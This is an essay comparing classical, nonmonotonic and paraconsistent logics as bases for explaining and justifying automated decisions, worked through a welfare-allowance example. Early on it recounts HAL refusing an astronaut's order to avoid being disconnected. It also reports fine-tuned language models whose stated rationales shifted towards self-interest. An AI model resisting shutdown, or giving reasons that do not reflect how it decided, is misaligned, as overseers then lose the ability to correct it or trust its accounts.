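# Choosing a logic for explaining and justifying AI decisions: classical, nonmonotonic and paraconsistent options compared

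## What an accountable AI decision must explain, and the three families of logic

In logic-based artificial intelligence, people write facts and rules in a formal language and a program works out what follows from them. This suits decisions governed by written rules, such as who qualifies for a benefit. It also helps anyone who must later answer for the decision, because the program can print the steps that led to it. What counts as a step differs between formal logics, so the same facts and rules may lead to a grant under one logic, a refusal under another and no answer under a third.

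In *Accountability of Logic in the New Age of Artificial Intelligence*, the logician David Pearce (2022) asks: if logic can provide explanations and justifications, which logic? He was irritated by a technical paper in which Shen and Eiter argued for 25 pages in favour of one reading of a rule language, then left users to choose between it and its main rival. Pearce (2024), in *Logic, Accountability and Design*, calls this habit choosing à la carte and considers it a serious drawback for accountability. An office that turns someone down can point to its rules, but that only partly justifies the decision if the same rules would have led to a grant under another respectable logic. Cabalar and Pearce, in an extended abstract also titled *Logic, Accountability and Design*, conclude that logic itself needs to be accountable, and they propose adequacy conditions that a logic should meet before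 anyone relies on it.

### Accountability

Pearce takes the term from the ART principles (accountability, responsibility, transparency), which the computer scientist Virginia Dignum proposed for the design of AI systems in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2017). Accountability is the need to explain and justify decisions and actions to users and others with whom the system interacts. Responsibility concerns the people around the system and how its decisions link back to their actions. Transparency means that someone can describe, inspect and reproduce the mechanism the system uses to make decisions.

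Dignum attaches two requirements to accountability. The decision-making algorithm must allow the decision to be derived and explained, and the system needs some representation of the moral values and social norms that hold where it operates. The first requirement is close to what a formal logic is designed to do. The second concerns the premises, so a logic cannot meet it unless somebody writes the norms down.

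The standard definition of accountability outside computing comes from the political scientist Mark Bovens, quoted in *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026). He defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Software fits the role of actor badly. *Follow the Norm* (Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI systems lack legal personhood, and treats a model only as a "proxy actor" for the purposes of an audit. *Bringing A.R.T. to A.I*, an article from the UN telecommunications agency ITU, similarly describes a self-driving car as an artefact that represents its makers, its owner and the authorities that let it on the road. So an "accountable AI system" is shorthand for a system that gives the office the material it needs to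 answer for the decision.

Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, found no settled definition of accountability across disciplines; one review they cite counted 113 distinct conceptions in 217 articles on non-governmental organisations alone. They found wide agreement on the process, in which the actor gives an account, the forum probes it, and the forum then judges. The probing phase is the hardest for a logic-based system. A printed derivation may do as a first account, but the person affected will then ask about things that did not happen, such as why the outcome was not different or what would have changed it.

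### Explanation and justification

Pearce illustrates the difference between explaining and justifying with HAL, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which refuses an order from the astronaut Dave. When Dave asks why in Pearce's version, HAL answers that it has read his lips, that he plans to disconnect it, and that this cuts the mission's probability of success to 0.05 per cent.

Even if HAL's answer is entirely true, Dave learns from it only what produced the refusal. He still has no reason to accept the refusal, because the answer doesn't address the point in dispute, which is whether the success of a mission may outweigh the life of a crew member. Pearce classifies the answer as a "technical explanation" and insists that technical explanations are not justifications.

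An explanation, then, is an account of how or why a system reached an output. A justification gives reasons that show the output was right to reach by accepted rules or norms. AI researchers have not agreed on definitions of either word, as Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, note, but most would recognise the distinction. (Description logic, a family of languages for defining concepts and their relations, has a technical use of "justification" as well: a minimal set of axioms that entails a conclusion. By the definitions just given, such a set is an explanation first, and becomes a justification only if people accept the axioms.)

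*Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) describes two loan refusals that show the difference between explaining a decision and justifying it. In the first, a method for attributing a model's output to its inputs breaks the applicant's risk score into parts. The score starts at 0.4; low income adds 0.2, recent defaults add 0.3 and a stable job subtracts 0.1. The total of 0.8 is over the bank's threshold, so the bank refuses. In the second, the bank tells the applicant that her debts exceed 45 per cent of her income, that its credit policy forbids loans above that ratio, and that the policy rests on a regulation against over-indebtedness. She can object that she has just found a permanent job, and the bank then has to say why the limit still applies. An applicant given only the score breakdown can't object in this way, because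 it contains no rule to dispute.

Tajouri and colleagues go further and measure a justification by whether its recipient accepts it. That seems the wrong measure for comparing logics, since a persuasive clerk can win acceptance for a bad decision. Pearce instead asks what an ideally rational agent would accept, which at least makes justification depend on argument rather than psychology. Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue from earlier research that people affected by a decision ask why the outcome is right as well as how it came about, and that most explainable AI methods answer only the second question.

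Knoks and Slavkovik separate two questions about an action. The first is why it is right, which can be answered by citing a reason, for example that you should give to the doctors because people are dying. The second is why that fact is a reason at all. Answering it requires a substantive moral theory, and a utilitarian and a Kantian will answer it differently even if they agree on the first. The refused borrower can likewise ask why the bank said no, and separately whether a limit of 45 per cent is fair. A logic can answer the first question by showing that the refusal follows from the facts and the policy, but it can't answer the second.

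The narrower service is still useful because institutions often fail to provide it. Brandes examined 25 of the statements that online platforms must issue under EU law when they restrict content. In 18 of them, no free text explained why the item fell under the rule. A formal derivation contains this missing step. The sample is small, though, and a language model coded the statements, with Brandes checking the coding.

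Language models can also write fluent reasons for their decisions, but researchers still dispute whether those reasons report the process that produced the decision. When Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned three models on examples that broke ordinary norms of fairness, the models' stated rationales shifted from safety towards self-interest, and an instruction in the prompt could override the effect. In a logic-based system, the derivation that yields the decision is also its explanation, so the stated reasons need not differ from the process. However, Cabalar and Pearce doubt that non-experts can understand such explanations in practice, since a real system may run through so many steps that even its developer cannot survey them.

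### Premises, proofs and models

A logic typically consists of a language together with a deductive system, a semantics, or both, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000). In the simplest languages, letters stand for whole statements and a few symbols negate or combine them: ¬p for "not p", p ∧ q for "p and q", p ∨ q for "p or q", and p → q for "if p then q". Premises are the statements one starts from, which in a decision system are the facts of the case and the rules. A conclusion is a statement that follows from the premises.

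The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* explains that, in the ordinary sense, a sentence "follows" from a set of sentences if, by logic alone, it must be true if they all are. Logicians have two ways of making this exact. For an example, let p stand for "the form is unsigned" and q for "the office returns the form", with p and p → q as the premises.

One way is by proof. A proof is a finite list of lines, each of which is either a premise or comes from earlier lines by a permitted rule of inference. Here three lines are enough:

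1. p (premise)
2. p → q (premise)
3. q (from lines 1 and 2, by the rule known as modus ponens)

The other way is by models. Consider every way in which p and q could be true or false. Classical logic, the standard logic, in which every statement is true or false, treats "if p then q" like this:

| p | q | p → q |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | false |
| false | true | true |
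| false | false | true |

A model of the premises is a row in which all of them are true. Only the top row makes both p and p → q true, and q is true there, so q follows. Without the premise p, three rows are models, and q is false in the bottom one, so q no longer follows. That row is a countermodel, and it provides a decent explanation: the program did not conclude that the office returns the form because the form may have been signed.

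For classical logic, the two methods always agree on which conclusions follow from which premises. This relation between premises and conclusions is called the logic's consequence relation. We write C(Γ) for all the conclusions that follow from a set of premises Γ (the Greek letter gamma). Two logics with the same language differ if they give a different C(Γ) for some Γ.

Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), who study machines that refuse commands in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, hold that a justification must show why another decision would not have been possible. A conclusion in classical logic meets this demand almost literally, because no model of the premises makes the conclusion false. However, this justifies a decision only if the premises have a model, and contradictory premises have none.

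### Three families and three grounds for choosing

A deductive system is correct only if its rules match inferences that really are valid. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deductive-Theoretic Conceptions of Logical Consequence* observes that there are rival theories about which inferences are valid. Pearce sorts the candidate logics for use in AI into three families.

- Classical logic and its extensions keep the classical principles and at most add vocabulary; the typical member is first-order logic, which can speak of "all" and "some" individuals.
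- Deviant logics reject some classical principle (the name implies no reproach), as intuitionistic logic, the best-known constructive logic, rejects the principle that "p or not p" holds for every p.
- Nonmonotonic logics allow a new premise to remove a conclusion drawn before, as happens in answer set programming, a rule language in which "not p" can mean "p cannot be derived".

The first two families are mostly monotonic, meaning that adding premises never removes a conclusion. Formally, if Δ contains every premise in Γ, then C(Δ) contains everything in C(Γ). The families are not sharply separate, because a nonmonotonic logic can be built on a monotonic one. Answer set programming, for example, is built on here-and-there logic, which is deviant.

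Pearce also names three grounds for choosing a logic. One is the principles of truth and inference that the logic accepts. His examples include excluded middle, which is the "p or not p" just mentioned, and explosion, the classical principle that anything follows from a contradiction. Explosion clearly matters to an office with faulty records, since those records may contradict each other.

Another ground for choosing a logic is the general properties of its consequence relation, such as whether a computer can work out the conclusions, or whether a conclusion can be added to the premises without changing the other conclusions. The last ground is expressive need. Some applications require statements that a person *must* do something or that an official *knows* something, and a language with only the four symbols above cannot express them. The three grounds may favour different logics.

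### A running case: the allowance

A small example is enough to produce different conclusions under the three families of logic. It involves a type of automated decision that Kolářová and Schmude describe, in which software applies rules that people have already made, as in welfare eligibility checks.

The rule entitles a person on a low income (l) to an allowance (e), except students (s), unless the student cares for a child (c). It stays in words for now because none of the symbols introduced so far means "except", and logics differ in how they express it. A woman whose low income is beyond doubt applies. The office's file mentions a child only in variant C.

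| Variant | What the office has on file | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing about study | Missing information |
| B | She is a student | An exception |
| C | She is a student with a child | An exception to the exception |
| D | Two registers disagree on whether she is a student | A contradiction |

A second benefit, a travel refund (t), goes to students under one rule and to non-students under another. The two rules matter most in variant A, where nobody at the office can tell which one applies to her.

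## By what standards a logic can be chosen

Suppose the office's program grants the allowance in variant A, where the file has no information about study, while a program with the same rules but a different logic reaches no conclusion. If an auditor asks why the office uses the first program, a mere preference for its logic is a poor answer, and Cabalar and Pearce want to rule it out.

1. An accountable system must be able to explain its decisions to the people they affect, in terms those people can follow.
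2. A logic-based system explains a decision by showing steps of reasoning, and its logic determines which steps it may take.
3. The logics in use in AI compete with one another. Philosophers of science used to treat logic as neutral between theories, but an engineer who picks one of these logics takes a position.
4. Most research on explaining logic-based systems adds readable explanations on top of a logic and takes the adequacy of the logic for granted.
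5. The explanations therefore rest on an assumption that nobody has defended, and anyone who relies on a logic for accountability owes reasons for the logic itself.

The premises seem hard to dispute. The further claim that the choice must not be left to users is less secure, because a user may have good reasons for choosing a particular logic. In the paper Pearce objected to, Shen and Eiter wrote that "it is upon the users to choose" between readings built on classical logic and readings built on equilibrium logic (a nonmonotonic logic that extends answer set programming). Pearce's own quotation from the paper shows that they meant a choice to suit a specific application, not a choice by taste.

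Shen and Eiter (2020), in *Constraint Monotonicity, Epistemic Splitting and Foundedness Can in General Be Too Strong*, describe a "spectrum of possibilities" and decline to call their own approach superior. They have since moved closer to Pearce. In *Refining Gelfond's Rationality Principle* (2025), they argue that it seems infeasible in general to prove that a reading of the language yields exactly the intended solutions to every problem, so researchers need general principles for comparing readings. Both sides now want principles but disagree about which ones. An office that fixes one logic for all allowance cases and publishes its reasons would probably satisfy both sides, while picking a logic for each applicant would satisfy neither.

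### Carnap's explication

Cabalar and Pearce take their method from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who set it out in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). Explication replaces an inexact concept, the explicandum, with an exact one, the explicatum. Carnap held that there is no fact about whether an explicatum is correct, since the concept it replaces is too inexact to settle the matter. One can only ask whether it is satisfactory, and for this he named four requirements:

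- **Similarity:** people can use the explicatum in most cases where they used the explicandum, though the two may differ considerably.
- **Exactness:** explicit rules govern its use and connect it to a system of scientific concepts.
- **Fruitfulness:** it helps people to state many general laws or, for a logical concept, theorems.
- **Simplicity:** it is as simple as the other three requirements permit.

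In the allowance rule, the word "except" is an explicandum. Under one candidate explicatum, "except students" means "provided that she is not a student", which requires somebody to establish that she isn't one. Under another, it means "provided that nothing shows she is a student". Both can be made exact, and neither is obviously simpler. They differ in variant A, where only the second leads to a grant, so the choice has to rest on similarity to the explicandum. Judging similarity requires finding out what benefit offices do when a file doesn't show whether the applicant is a student, and what the drafters intended, neither of which a theorem can establish.

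### Gelfond's criteria and the three types of conditions

Most developers of logic-based systems have avoided committing to a method like Carnap's. Cabalar and Pearce name Michael Gelfond, a founder of answer set programming, as an exception. He wants to understand commonsense notions such as belief, default and causality, and to build software agents that observe the world and act towards goals. In 2011 he listed four criteria for a suitable language, which he and Yuanlin Zhang revised in 2014. Pearce matches most of the criteria to Carnap's requirements.

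| Criterion | What the language should offer | Nearest requirement in Carnap |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity (2011, 2014) | Simple syntax and an intuitive meaning for the logical vocabulary | Simplicity |
| Elegance (2011, 2014) | Simple, elegant mathematics that people can use | Exactness |
| Expressiveness (2011) | Systematic ways to represent belief, defaults, causality and so on | Fruitfulness |
| Relevance (2011) | Many interesting computational problems reduce to reasoning in it | Fruitfulness |
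| Naturalness (2014) | Constructs close to the natural language they formalise | Similarity |
| Stability (2014) | Informally equivalent texts come out formally equivalent | None given |
| Elaboration tolerance (2014) | Room for new constructs without substantial changes to the rest | Exactness, fruitfulness |

Stability under rewording matters a good deal to an office. The allowance rule excludes "students, unless the student cares for a child", which a drafter might rewrite as "students who do not care for a child". Nobody would expect the new wording to change who gets the money. If it did, the office would struggle to defend its logic to the people who lost the allowance.

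Cabalar and Pearce turn these ideas into three types of conditions, which they phrase as questions.

- **Type I** concerns sound design. Is the system a logic at all? Does it rest on a known logic, or combine known logics?
- **Type II** concerns the concepts to be formalised. Does the logic capture them adequately and offer suitable reasoning about them? Does it take in new cases without ad hoc adjustments, and does it have desirable formal properties?
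- **Type III** concerns explanation. Can people combine the logic with methods of explanation? Can they break an explanation into steps simple enough for a person to understand and rationally accept?

They admit that the question "Is it logic?" may look circular, but keep it as an imprecise first test, mainly to catch formalisms defined only for a restricted syntax and by ad hoc means. For a nonmonotonic system, they also look for an underlying monotonic logic that can show when two sets of rules are interchangeable in every context. A combined logic should preserve the behavior of the logics it combines. For example, if someone adds operators for knowledge to answer set programming, programs without those operators should behave as before.

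Speed appears on neither Gelfond's list nor Carnap's. Cabalar and Pearce accept that a computer must eventually process the language, and they allow tractability among the formal properties of Type II, but they want conceptual adequacy to come first. They find the same order in a 2013 paper by Jones, Artikis and Pitt on building social concepts such as trust into software. In that paper's method, designers first describe the phenomenon in ordinary language, then formalise it, considering only what the formal language can express, and finally simplify it for the computer.

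This order makes sense for accountability because an office that starts from the fastest logic has no full version of its rule to compare the program with, so it can't tell which applicants the simplification harms. Speed still matters, because an office whose logic is too slow will end up running an approximation, which it then has to defend as well.

### Can logics be rivals at all?

Premise 3 assumes that different logics can be real rivals. The philosopher W. V. Quine doubted this. In *Philosophy of Logic* (1970), he argued that someone who denies a classical law, such as the law that p and "not p" are never both true, no longer means by "not" what others mean and has only changed the subject. In *Deviant Logic* (1974), Susan Haack distinguished deviant logics from extensions of classical logic and argued that deviant logics can be real rivals to it, because some difference in meaning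 need not remove all disagreement.

Quine has a point about rule languages. If "not s" in a program means "s cannot be derived", a classical logician can accept it as a remark about derivations. But if one office pays the allowance and another doesn't, they still disagree about whether to pay it, even if they mean different things by "not".

JC Beall and Greg Restall defend a pluralist view in *Logical Pluralism* (2006). On their view, an argument is valid if its conclusion is true in every case in which its premises are true, and "case" can mean a complete possible world, a situation that leaves matters open, or a stage in a mathematical construction. Each meaning yields a different logic, which they consider legitimate. The office would still have to choose among these logics by saying which kind of case an applicant's file resembles, and why.

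Other philosophers choose a logic as scientists choose a theory, by its fit with the evidence and by virtues such as strength, simplicity, elegance and unifying power. Erickson (2024), in *A Contextual Account of Explanation in Logic*, doubts that the method can settle much. Timothy Williamson, who counts deductive strength as a virtue and wants to keep classical mathematics, uses it to arrive at classical logic. Graham Priest also uses the method, but he favours expressive power and wants a theory that can accommodate a predicate for its own truths, and he arrives at a paraconsistent logic. Ole Hjortland, another supporter of the method, accepts that its users need not agree on the criteria or their weights. A further problem is which logic to use while weighing the candidates.

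Cabalar and Pearce don't assign weights to their conditions either. But their task is easier because they don't need to find the one true logic. An office that wants to formalise exceptions and missing information has a fairly definite purpose, and people who share a purpose can more easily agree on what matters.

### Who owes a justification

Gabbay and Schlechta (2018), in *Conditionals and modularity in general logics*, place the burden of proof on anyone who departs from classical logic. They call a logic "bold" if its results diverge from the classical ones, whether it adds conclusions, drops them, or does both. Extensions such as modal logic are exempt. If classical logic corresponds to truth, a bold logic will sometimes be wrong, and they call it "just foolishness" unless it has a justification as a fourth component, alongside a language, a proof theory and a semantics.

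One proposed justification for a bold logic is that its total benefits over all cases are at least as great as its total drawbacks. The drawbacks include computation and false results. How much a false result matters depends on the task. Mistaking a blond man for a dark-haired one matters little to someone ordering hair dye but a great deal to someone hunting a blond killer. The benefits arise where classical logic is too weak to decide. For example, a vague noise in the jungle doesn't prove that there is a lion, but it is still sensible to climb a tree.

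An office that wants to assume applicants are not students until something shows otherwise could count the wrong payments and compare them with the delay and paperwork it avoids. This comparison is a useful test, but a favourable total doesn't justify a wrong refusal to the person who receives it, since the benefits went to other people.

The exemption for classical logic is also too broad. In variant D the registers contradict each other, so by explosion classical logic yields both a grant and a refusal, and an office that uses it on such files needs to justify that choice.

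In *Aristotle's Original Idea For and Against Logic in the era of AI*, Kakas (2025) thinks that the absolute necessity of mathematical proof is the wrong standard for AI, which has to fit with human thought. He prefers defeasible argument, in which a stronger counterargument can defeat a conclusion. In Carnap's terms, he gives most weight to similarity, here similarity to human reasoning. This seems right for everyday rules with exceptions, but similarity can't be the only standard, because people also reason badly.

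### Are the criteria too vague?

Gelfond's criteria may not be able to settle a real dispute, because everyone wants a logic that is clear, elegant and relevant. Another of his principles, that a reasoner should believe nothing it is not forced to believe, shows the difficulty. Shen and Eiter point out that people can interpret this principle in different ways and so arrive at different readings of answer set programming.

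One reply is to replace the slogans with formal properties. *Splitting Epistemic Logic Programs* (2018), by Cabalar, Jorge Fandinno and Luis Fariñas del Cerro, compares six readings of a rule language that can express what is known. Three of them meet the requirement that adding a constraint about knowledge may remove solutions but never create new ones. Two pass a stricter test, on evaluating a program in layers, and only one also rules out beliefs that support themselves. Formal criteria can therefore sort the candidates, but the same three researchers developed the one reading that passes every test.

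Shen and Eiter reject the first test as a general requirement. Suppose a program contains only a rule that an applicant is a student or a non-student, and a constraint that forbids any solution in which the office does not know that she is a student. A reading that passes the test gives no solution. Shen and Eiter expect one, in which the office knows that she is a student. This looks alarming, because the office knows it only as a result of the constraint requiring it to. They argue that a constraint should help to build the solutions, whereas a query filters them afterwards. Their view is more natural if the alternatives are options, such as which of two letters to send. People can use the formal test to settle the matter only after they agree on what the constraint is for.

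Pearce also hopes for theorems that single out one logic. His model is Per Lindström's theorem of 1969, which identifies classical first-order logic as the strongest logic with two particular properties. Pearce reports a similar result that, under some general assumptions, equilibrium logic is the only system with a certain pair of properties. One is well-supportedness, which roughly means that the rules can establish every accepted statement without circular reasoning. But Shen and Eiter extend this notion in their own way and find that equilibrium logic violates it. Even precise criteria therefore involve judgement in how people define them, but an auditor can at least see where someone used that judgement.

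### Does the logic matter to users?

Tsai and Carroll (2022), in *Logic and Pragmatics in AI Explanation*, treat an explanation as a speech act that must be intelligible, trustworthy and useful to its recipient. An accurate computational model that users can't understand therefore doesn't qualify as an explanation. One might conclude that designers should work on wording and test it with applicants, and that the underlying logic hardly matters because applicants never see it.

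This is nearly right for easy cases. In variant C, the file shows whether each condition is met, and most logics would support the same explanation, "You qualify because your income is low and you care for a child."

The best-known pragmatic theory of explanation shows why the harder cases are different. Erickson adapts it from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, for whom an explanation answers a question of the form "why this, in contrast to those alternatives?" An applicant who asks why the office refused her may want to know why it did so instead of paying her, or instead of asking for more documents. Context alone settles which question she is asking, and each needs a different answer. But the answer, together with the relevant background knowledge, must also imply that the thing in question is true and the alternatives are false, and whether it does depends on the logic.

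In variant A, "Because nothing on file shows that she is a student" is a clear and useful answer to why the office granted the allowance. It completes the explanation in a logic that lets the office draw conclusions from missing information. In classical logic, with "except students" read as "provided that she is not a student", the grant doesn't follow, so the sentence doesn't explain it, even if it tests well with users. Erickson accepts that her account uses a logic in this way and would let people choose it on pragmatic grounds. They would still have to defend that choice, and an applicant has less reason to trust a letter stating that "the rules require this result" if the result depends on a choice the office can't defend.

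## Classical logic: proofs and minimal sets of premises as explanations

A drafter who uses classical logic can write the allowance rule as a single conditional:

l ∧ (¬s ∨ c) → e

If the applicant has a low income, and either is not a student or cares for a child, then she is entitled to the allowance. The condition ¬s ("the applicant is not a student") replaces the word "except".

Variant C is the easy case. The file contains l, s and c, and the grant has a short proof:

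1. c (premise)
2. ¬s ∨ c (from line 1, because "p or q" follows from q)
3. l (premise)
4. l ∧ (¬s ∨ c) (from lines 2 and 3)
5. l ∧ (¬s ∨ c) → e (premise)
6. e (from lines 4 and 5, by modus ponens)

The office can give this proof as its explanation, or it can list only the premises that the proof needs, which are l, c and the rule. These form a minimal set, meaning that together they entail e and no smaller part of the set does. In description logic, such a set is called a "justification". The set doesn't contain s, so her being a student played no part in the grant. The letter "You qualify because your income is low and you care for a child" is roughly the minimal set in English.

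### Why a few premises are enough

An office's file may hold hundreds of statements, but the explanation above mentions only three. It can safely leave out the rest because classical logic is monotonic, meaning that adding premises never invalidates a conclusion. Every model of the whole file is also a model of those three statements, and e is true in every model of the three, so e is true in every model of the file. An auditor who accepts the three statements can therefore accept e without reading the rest of the file. If the rules had defaults, another statement in the file could undo the conclusion.

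Monotonicity also makes a minimal set easy to find. A program removes one premise at a time, checks whether the conclusion still follows, and puts the premise back if it doesn't. One pass is enough because a premise needed in a larger set is still needed in a smaller one.

A conclusion may have several minimal sets. If the applicant is not a student and also cares for a child, then {l, ¬s, rule} and {l, c, rule} both entail the grant. *Rethinking Explanations* (Mahmood, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a known example in which a chain of n steps with two routes at each step gives 2ⁿ minimal sets, or over a million for 20 steps. So someone who refutes the one set the office sent her hasn't necessarily refuted the decision.

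Proofs vary even more, because they also depend on the rules of inference. Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues (2025), in *The Shape of EL Proofs*, compared three systems of inference rules for one family of description logics and found that they produce differently shaped proofs. Minimal sets depend only on what follows from what, so they are the same under all three systems. But they leave the reader to work out how the premises interact, which can be hard. Consider an example that Borgwardt, Hirsch and colleagues (2020) used in *In the Eye of the Beholder*:

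- Every cell culture contains a cell and contains only cells.
- Every cell culture is a material object.
- Every material object contains an atom.
- Every cell is a compound.
- Nothing is both an atom and a compound.

These five statements entail that there are no cell cultures. Each looks harmless, and a reader who gets only the list may take a while to find the problem. The proof shows what went wrong. A cell culture contains an atom, and since it contains only cells, that atom is a cell and therefore a compound, which is impossible. The drafter had used "contains" both for cells in a dish and for atoms in a cell.

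A proof can also certify a result without explaining it. A program can check a proof one line at a time without an overview of the argument, and a reader who follows every line may still not see why the result holds. According to *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues, 2020), the earliest expert systems printed the rules that led to a decision, and critics complained that these traces did not show the system's goals or strategy. Čyras and colleagues doubt that modern systems are explainable merely because they are symbolic.

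### Missing information and exceptions

The other variants are harder for classical logic. The results also depend on whether the drafter puts the exceptions inside the rule, as above, or writes l → e and s → ¬e as separate strict rules.

| Variant | One rule with the exceptions inside | Separate strict rules |
|---|---|---|
| A: nothing about study | Neither e nor ¬e | e, but also ¬s |
| B: student | Neither e nor ¬e | Contradiction |
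| C: student with a child | e | Contradiction |

Under the single rule, variant A has a countermodel to the grant, in which the applicant is a student without a child, so the grant does not follow. If someone asserts that she is not a student, ¬s replaces c in the proof above and the grant follows. A program can find such missing premises by abduction, which means searching for statements that would yield the conclusion if added. Here either ¬s or c would do, so the office can write: "We can pay you if you confirm that you are not a student, or that you care for a child." This letter is clear and honest, but she gets no money until she answers it, and an office with thousands of incomplete files will send a letter for each one.

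In variant B, neither a grant nor a refusal follows, because the rule only covers when people are entitled, not when they aren't. To derive refusals, the drafter has to change "if" to "if and only if". Even then, ¬e follows only after somebody adds ¬c, because a student might have a child that isn't recorded in the file. Many offices would assume there is no child if the file doesn't mention one, but classical logic allows this only if they add that assumption as a premise.

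Separate strict rules look more like a statute, which often states a general rule in one section and an exception in another. In variant B, however, they entail both e and ¬e. Each conclusion has its own minimal set, {l, l → e} for e and {s, s → ¬e} for ¬e, and the logic gives the office no reason to prefer either. Classical logic is monotonic, so the exception can add a conclusion but can't cancel the one already there. The premises now have no model, so anything follows from them. Adding a third rule for students with children doesn't help in variant C, because the conflict from variant B remains.

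Variant A's error is less obvious. Her low income implies e, and e together with s → ¬e implies ¬s. The office would conclude from her low income that she is not a student, which nobody who wrote the exception can have meant.

### "Why her and not me?"

People often compare themselves with someone who got what they wanted. *Can You Tell the Difference?* (Koopmann, Mahmood and colleagues, 2025) describes an imaginary hiring process in which a candidate gets an interview if she is qualified and has published in a journal. She counts as qualified if she leads a group or has funding. Alice meets all these conditions. Bob is a postdoc with a publication that the records don't list as a journal article, and he doesn't get an interview.

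Explaining the two outcomes separately can produce explanations that don't match. A minimal set for Alice might include her journal article and her group, while abduction might identify Bob's lack of a journal article and funding. Both explanations are correct, but the first uses the group as the way to qualify and the second uses funding. A contrastive explanation uses the same one for both people: each has published, but only Alice's publication is in a journal and only she has funding.

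Mahmood and colleagues (2026) developed a related method. Their program takes a minimal set for Alice, replaces her name with Bob's, and sorts the resulting statements into those on file and those that are missing. If the missing statements would contradict the file, it also lists the conflict. In the hiring example, the rules bar postdocs from leading groups, so it would make little sense to tell Bob "you should have led a group". The method can also explain why the system put a single person in one category when somebody expected another. In a test on 41 knowledge bases, the explanations named one missing statement on average and took about 0.4 seconds to compute. The researchers did not ask people whether the explanations helped.

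Comparison can also simplify explanations. The example with 2ⁿ minimal sets has only one smallest contrastive explanation, because the two people differ in a single fact at the start of the chain. Comparison does not help in this way for every logic or every question, though. According to *Why this and not that?* (2025), most contrastive explanation problems in propositional logic belong to a complexity class believed to be harder than NP.

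The student in variant B could ask why the office pays the student in variant C and not her. Both have low incomes, but only the student in variant C has a child on file. This answer requires only that the grant doesn't follow from the premises in variant B, so it works even though classical logic can't derive a refusal there. It explains why the student in variant B hasn't received a grant, but the office would need more premises to justify turning her down.

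### Explaining learned classifiers

Classical logic can also explain the decisions of systems that aren't written as rules. A classifier, such as a program that sorts loan applications into good and bad risks, is a function from features to classes. *Logic for Explainable AI* (Darwiche, 2023) shows how to describe many classifiers, including decision trees, random forests and some neural networks, with one logical formula per class. Each formula is true of exactly the inputs in its class. Questions about a decision then become questions about what the formula entails.

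An abductive explanation is a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the decision, whatever the values of the others. A contrastive explanation, in this field, is a minimal set of features that someone could change to get a different decision without changing the others. For example, the allowance can be treated as a classifier with three yes-or-no features, low income (l), student (s) and child (c), that approves payment exactly when l ∧ (¬s ∨ c) is true. All three applicants below have a low income.

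| Applicant | Decision | Features that guarantee it | Features to change for another decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student, no child | Refuse | Student and child | Student; or child |
| Student, child | Pay | Income and child | Income; or child |
| Not a student, child | Pay | Income and student; or income and child | Income; or student and child together |

The guarantee in the top row omits income because the office refuses a student without a child, whatever her income. Sending more payslips would not help her.

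The two columns on the right determine each other. Every abductive explanation shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation. Otherwise, you could flip the decision by changing only the features in the contrastive explanation, even though the unchanged features in the abductive one guarantee that decision. The abductive explanations are exactly the minimal sets that share a feature with every contrastive explanation, and vice versa. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) traces this duality to Raymond Reiter's 1980s work on diagnosing faults, and programs use it to find all the explanations of a decision.

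Darwiche and Hirth, in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020), join all the guarantees with "or" and call the result the complete reason. For the non-student with a child, the complete reason is that her income is low and she either is not a student or cares for a child. This avoids presenting one sufficient reason as if it were the only one.

When features can take more than two values, a contrastive explanation guarantees only that some change to the features it lists would flip the decision, not that every change would. In Darwiche's example, a classifier flags a patient, Lara, for a disease. She has diabetes, is overweight and has blood type A. Her weight and blood type together form a contrastive explanation. The decision would flip if she were underweight with type O, but not if she were underweight with type AB. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual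 Explanations*, therefore add the new values and the features that must stay fixed. The student in the top row would learn that if she cared for a child and her income stayed low, she would get the allowance whether or not she was still a student.

They tested their method on 3,755 predictions from 21 public datasets. For ensembles of decision trees, an abductive explanation took 1.5 seconds on average and a counterfactual one 2.1 seconds. The counterfactual explanations changed about 2 features on average, compared with 2.3 for DiCE, a popular heuristic tool, and about 20 for an older optimisation method. DiCE was faster on the tree ensembles, but each of its results shows a new decision for only one altered case, whereas the logical method guarantees the new decision for every case that fits its description.

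The abductive explanations are less encouraging, averaging 9 features for the tree ensembles and almost 20 for the neural networks, on datasets with 27 features on average. The networks were tiny, with hidden layers of 16 and 8 neurons. An applicant probably can't use an explanation that lists 20 facts about her that jointly guaranteed a refusal, even though it is correct.

Short explanations can be unsatisfying too. Darwiche reports on a neural network that correctly classified a 256-pixel image as the digit 0. Three white pixels were enough to guarantee this decision, whatever the other pixels were. They explain the output completely, but they are no reason to believe that the image shows a zero. This explanation helps someone auditing the network, because it reveals that the network is right for a bad reason.

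### What people understand

There is little evidence on whether people understand proofs and minimal sets. Horridge and colleagues ran early experiments on what makes minimal sets in description logic hard to understand. Borgwardt and colleagues later studied proofs. They showed 16 students with basic training in logic four medical proofs each, including the one about cell cultures. Each student saw one long and one short proof as trees of formulas, and one long and one short proof as text. The students thought aloud while reading and rated the difficulty from 1 to 5. They rated the short proofs as easier in both formats. The researchers had expected beginners to do better with text and experienced students with formulas, but found no sign of this.

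*In the Head of the Beholder*, by Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues, adds three online studies in which most participants had never worked with propositional logic.

| Participants | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | A general reasoning test and a set of logic tasks | Test scores explained 30% of the variation in the logic tasks; the average score on the tasks was 16 out of 24 |
| 173 | Everyone saw trees and texts, both static and interactive | People ranked trees above texts but performed no better with them; the average score was 2.4 out of 12 |
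| 108 | Each person saw only trees or only texts, with easier tasks | The average score was 2.3 out of 6; the reasoning test did not predict it, so the researchers did not compare the formats |

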